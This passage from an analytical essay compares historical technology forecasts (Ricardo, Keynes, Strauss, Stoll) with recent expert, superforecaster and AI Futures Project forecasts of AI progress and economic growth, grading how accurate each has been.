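4. He is as rich as before and still makes his profit, but he can pay only about two-fifths of his workers.

Ricardo argued that owners could gain from machines while some workers lost, but he admitted that he had assumed a sudden change to make the principle clear. He thought real inventions came gradually and were mostly funded by new savings, so he expected less harm in practice and opposed discouraging the use of machines. The cotton handloom trade soon collapsed, although total employment in Britain grew. Ricardo's principle was right, but he didn't say how many workers would lose or for how long.

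In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes forecast that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high a century later, which requires growth of only 1.4–2.1% a year. He warned of "technological unemployment", which arises when inventions save labour faster than people find new uses for it, but he thought it would be temporary. He expected that people would eventually have enough for their basic needs and work about 15 hours a week.

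Income per person in Britain and the United States has already more than quadrupled since 1930, but the average British working week has fallen only from about 48 hours to about 32, partly because more people work part-time. Keynes was right about how fast income would grow, but he overestimated how much people would cut their hours as they got richer. He also said little about who would receive the gains, which matters because people on low pay can't afford to work the 15-hour week he predicted, however high the average income is.

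American unemployment stayed above 5% from 1958 to 1964, and many people blamed automation. In March 1964, a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. It argued that computers and automatic machines would soon produce almost unlimited goods with fewer and fewer workers, so the government should guarantee everyone an income.

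In February 1966, a national commission set up by Congress reported that output per hour had grown by about 3.2% a year since 1947, compared with 2% over the previous 35 years. It concluded that technical change had sped up but that there had been no sharp break, and that none was likely in the next ten years. It blamed high unemployment on weak demand. If output per hour grows by 3.2% a year and the workforce by 1.5%, for example, people have to buy about 4.7% more each year to keep everyone in work.

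The commission was right, since unemployment was already below 4% when it reported and productivity growth slowed in the 1970s. But a tax cut in 1964 and spending on the Vietnam War had raised demand, so the forecast in *The Triple Revolution* failed partly because government policy changed. The commission also accepted that automation would hurt some workers, and proposed public jobs and a minimum income for those who could not find work.

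### Electricity "too cheap to meter" and the internet

In September 1954, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". He gave no cost estimate, and instead cited scientists' progress in the 15 years since they split the atom. Some of his defenders later said he had been thinking of nuclear fusion. Nuclear fission now supplies almost a fifth of American electricity, but households still pay about 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. Strauss's mistake is easy to make because nuclear fuel is cheap, but reactors are expensive. If fuel is 15% of the cost of paying for and running a plant, free fuel would cut that cost by only 15%.

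Altman reused the phrase in 2025, writing that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp". He argued that once machines can build data centres, the cost of intelligence should fall to near the cost of electricity. By his figures, an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, so at American household prices a dollar of electricity would power about 17,000 queries. For simple questions, the forecast is already close to true. But heavy use can still cost a lot. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), many OpenAI employees now use AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day.

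Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had been online for two decades, made the opposite mistake in *Newsweek* in February 1995. He wrote that no online database would replace the daily newspaper, and he mocked the idea that people would shop online. He based this on the internet of the time, when searches returned piles of irrelevant files and there was no trustworthy way to send money. Companies solved both problems within a few years, and print newspapers lost most of their readers. However, about five-sixths of American retail spending still happens offline, so anyone who expected shops to disappear quickly was also wrong. Stoll's doubt that computers could replace good teachers has held up better.

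### Wrong direction, wrong speed and wrong distribution

| Forecast | Direction | Speed | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ricardo, 1821 | Right for some trades, not for total employment | No date given | Right that owners could gain at workers' expense |
| Keynes, 1930 | Right | Right for income, much too fast for leisure | Hardly considered |
| Strauss, 1954 | Wrong about price | No exact date given | Not considered |
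| *The Triple Revolution*, 1964 | Wrong about unemployment | Much too fast | Not tested, since mass unemployment did not come |
| National commission, 1966 | Right | Right | Right that some workers would lose |
| Stoll, 1995 | Wrong about newspapers and shopping | Expected almost no change | Not considered |

Keynes and the commission made the most accurate forecasts, and both assumed that growth would stay near its recent rate. Von Foerster's formula, which gave an infinite population in 2026, also extended a measured trend, but it assumed that growth would keep accelerating, and it failed. This is mild evidence against the accelerating version of the single-curve claim. It doesn't prove that steady growth is always the safer assumption, because anyone who assumed it in 1750 would have missed the Industrial Revolution.

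### Economists' forecasts of growth

Economists mostly reason about AI from past technologies. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters". Superforecasters have unusually good records of predicting world events. Between October 2025 and February 2026, respondents forecast American economic growth overall and in a scenario of rapid AI progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, including everything that freelance programmers and paralegals do.

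| Group | Expected growth, 2045–49 | Growth after rapid AI progress, 2045–49 | Typical range given for rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

An economy growing 2.5% a year doubles in 28 years, and one growing 3.5% doubles in 20. So even if AI outperforms people at most tasks, the median economist expects growth far below the explosive rates that some AI researchers predict. To explain their overall forecasts, economists cited historical growth rates, slow adoption and the record of general-purpose technologies. On average, they gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance.

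Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Better evidence about AI's capabilities would therefore leave much of the dispute unresolved. The sample is a weakness, since only 3% of the experts invited completed the survey, which took about eight hours. Adjusting the economists' results for experience and continent made little difference, but that adjustment can't correct the results if economists with a particular view of AI were more willing to take part.

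### Expert and public forecasts of AI capabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

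The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, experts gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters gave a median year of 2047.

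The panel also compared AI with past technologies. Experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity, a 24% chance that it would matter as much as farming, and an 11% chance that it would matter as much as the rise of humans. Their average rating had moved slightly towards farming since summer 2025.

Another of the panel's forecasts was nearly reached before the survey closed. When the survey began, METR's time horizon for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours, so more than four-fifths of the increase expected by December had come within three weeks.

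The same experts expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks by 2030. Going from 3.1 to 8 hours would take about 1.4 doublings, or nine months at METR's average rate since 2019, so that forecast also looks too slow.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public, have shifted much more. In 2020, the median date for the first general AI system was about fifty years away. By the end of 2024 it was 2031, and despite fast progress after that, it was October 2032 in late July 2026. The date for a "weakly general" system was then August 2028. These dates aren't comparable with the panel's because Metaculus uses a list of tests. One test for the first general system is assembling a model car, which requires progress in robotics.

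### Grading "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast based on AI's own trends. It describes a fictional company that automates its coding, then its research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later because they also allowed for much longer delays.

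AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, was one of the forecasters, so the forecasters were grading their own work.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
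| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so the forecasters moved their dates. The scenario's final acceleration begins about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

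Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gave 75% rather than 65%. METR's time horizon grew at 66% of the pace predicted in the forecasters' original graph, but that graph contained an error, and correcting it raised the figure to 104%. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised the overall grade to 70–90%. Part of the rise may have come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, where progress had been slow. The project also admitted some clear misses, such as the scenario's forecast that China would merge its AI projects.

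Forecasts based on AI's own trends can also be too slow. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast estimated when there would be enough computing power for transformative AI. In a retrospective quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander wrote that she had predicted spending and chip prices well but assumed that algorithms improved by 30% a year, when the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate makes algorithms 3.7 times as efficient and the second about 240 times. Her rate came mainly from research on an easy task. This error and a few smaller ones in the same direction were enough to make the whole forecast too slow.

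### The revisions of November 2026

Kokotajlo's dates got later during 2025, but in April 2026 AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 5 November, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in previous years, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. This is the strongest evidence so far that the research feedback loop has begun to speed up progress, but METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

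Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff would probably arrive in 2027. They took METR's estimate to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put events five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure. In August, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median date of February 2027. Because these futures were so unlikely under the model, they may be a poor guide if the model is wrong. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

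The evidence behind the change is also hard to check. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI soon afterwards published more detailed data on its own research and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam makes the broader objection that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. He found that the length of real tasks that AI completed reliably inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. This is a serious problem for anyone who extends benchmark trends to the whole economy. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, accepted the shift to earlier dates but put the chance of a fully automated researcher in 2027 at somewhat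 under 50%. He thought many forecasters were correcting for evidence they should have taken into account months before.

### Who has been more accurate so far

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated this progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

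| Forecasters | Main basis | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | Past technologies and growth rates | Main growth forecasts not yet due |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | A mixture | Too slow on METR's time horizon |
| AI Futures Project | AI's own trends | Somewhat too fast on most measures until late 2026 |

AI's own trends have therefore been the better guide to capabilities over a year or two. Economists who reason from steam and electricity are mainly forecasting growth and jobs, so this does not yet count against them. Even short-term forecasts can be too high on one measure and too low on another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose respondents, according to the AI Futures Project, expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81%, but AI companies earned about twice as much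 as respondents had predicted.

How accurate forecasters look also depends on who chooses the forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" predictions, such as Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Of the five it has settled, one came true. By contrast, the State of AI Report (2026) has graded all 69 of its own yearly forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 as correct and 13 as partly correct. Strauss and Stoll are famous because they were wrong, so we can't tell from their errors how often forecasters of their time failed.

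Many of the boldest AI forecasts remain unresolved. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight predictions from a 2024 essay that forecast AGI by 2027, and rated three on track, one wrong and four too early to judge. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 will be easier to check, but it assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. If companies extend their pauses and the date passes without the forecast coming true, it will be as hard to judge as *The Triple Revolution* would have been if Congress had acted on it.
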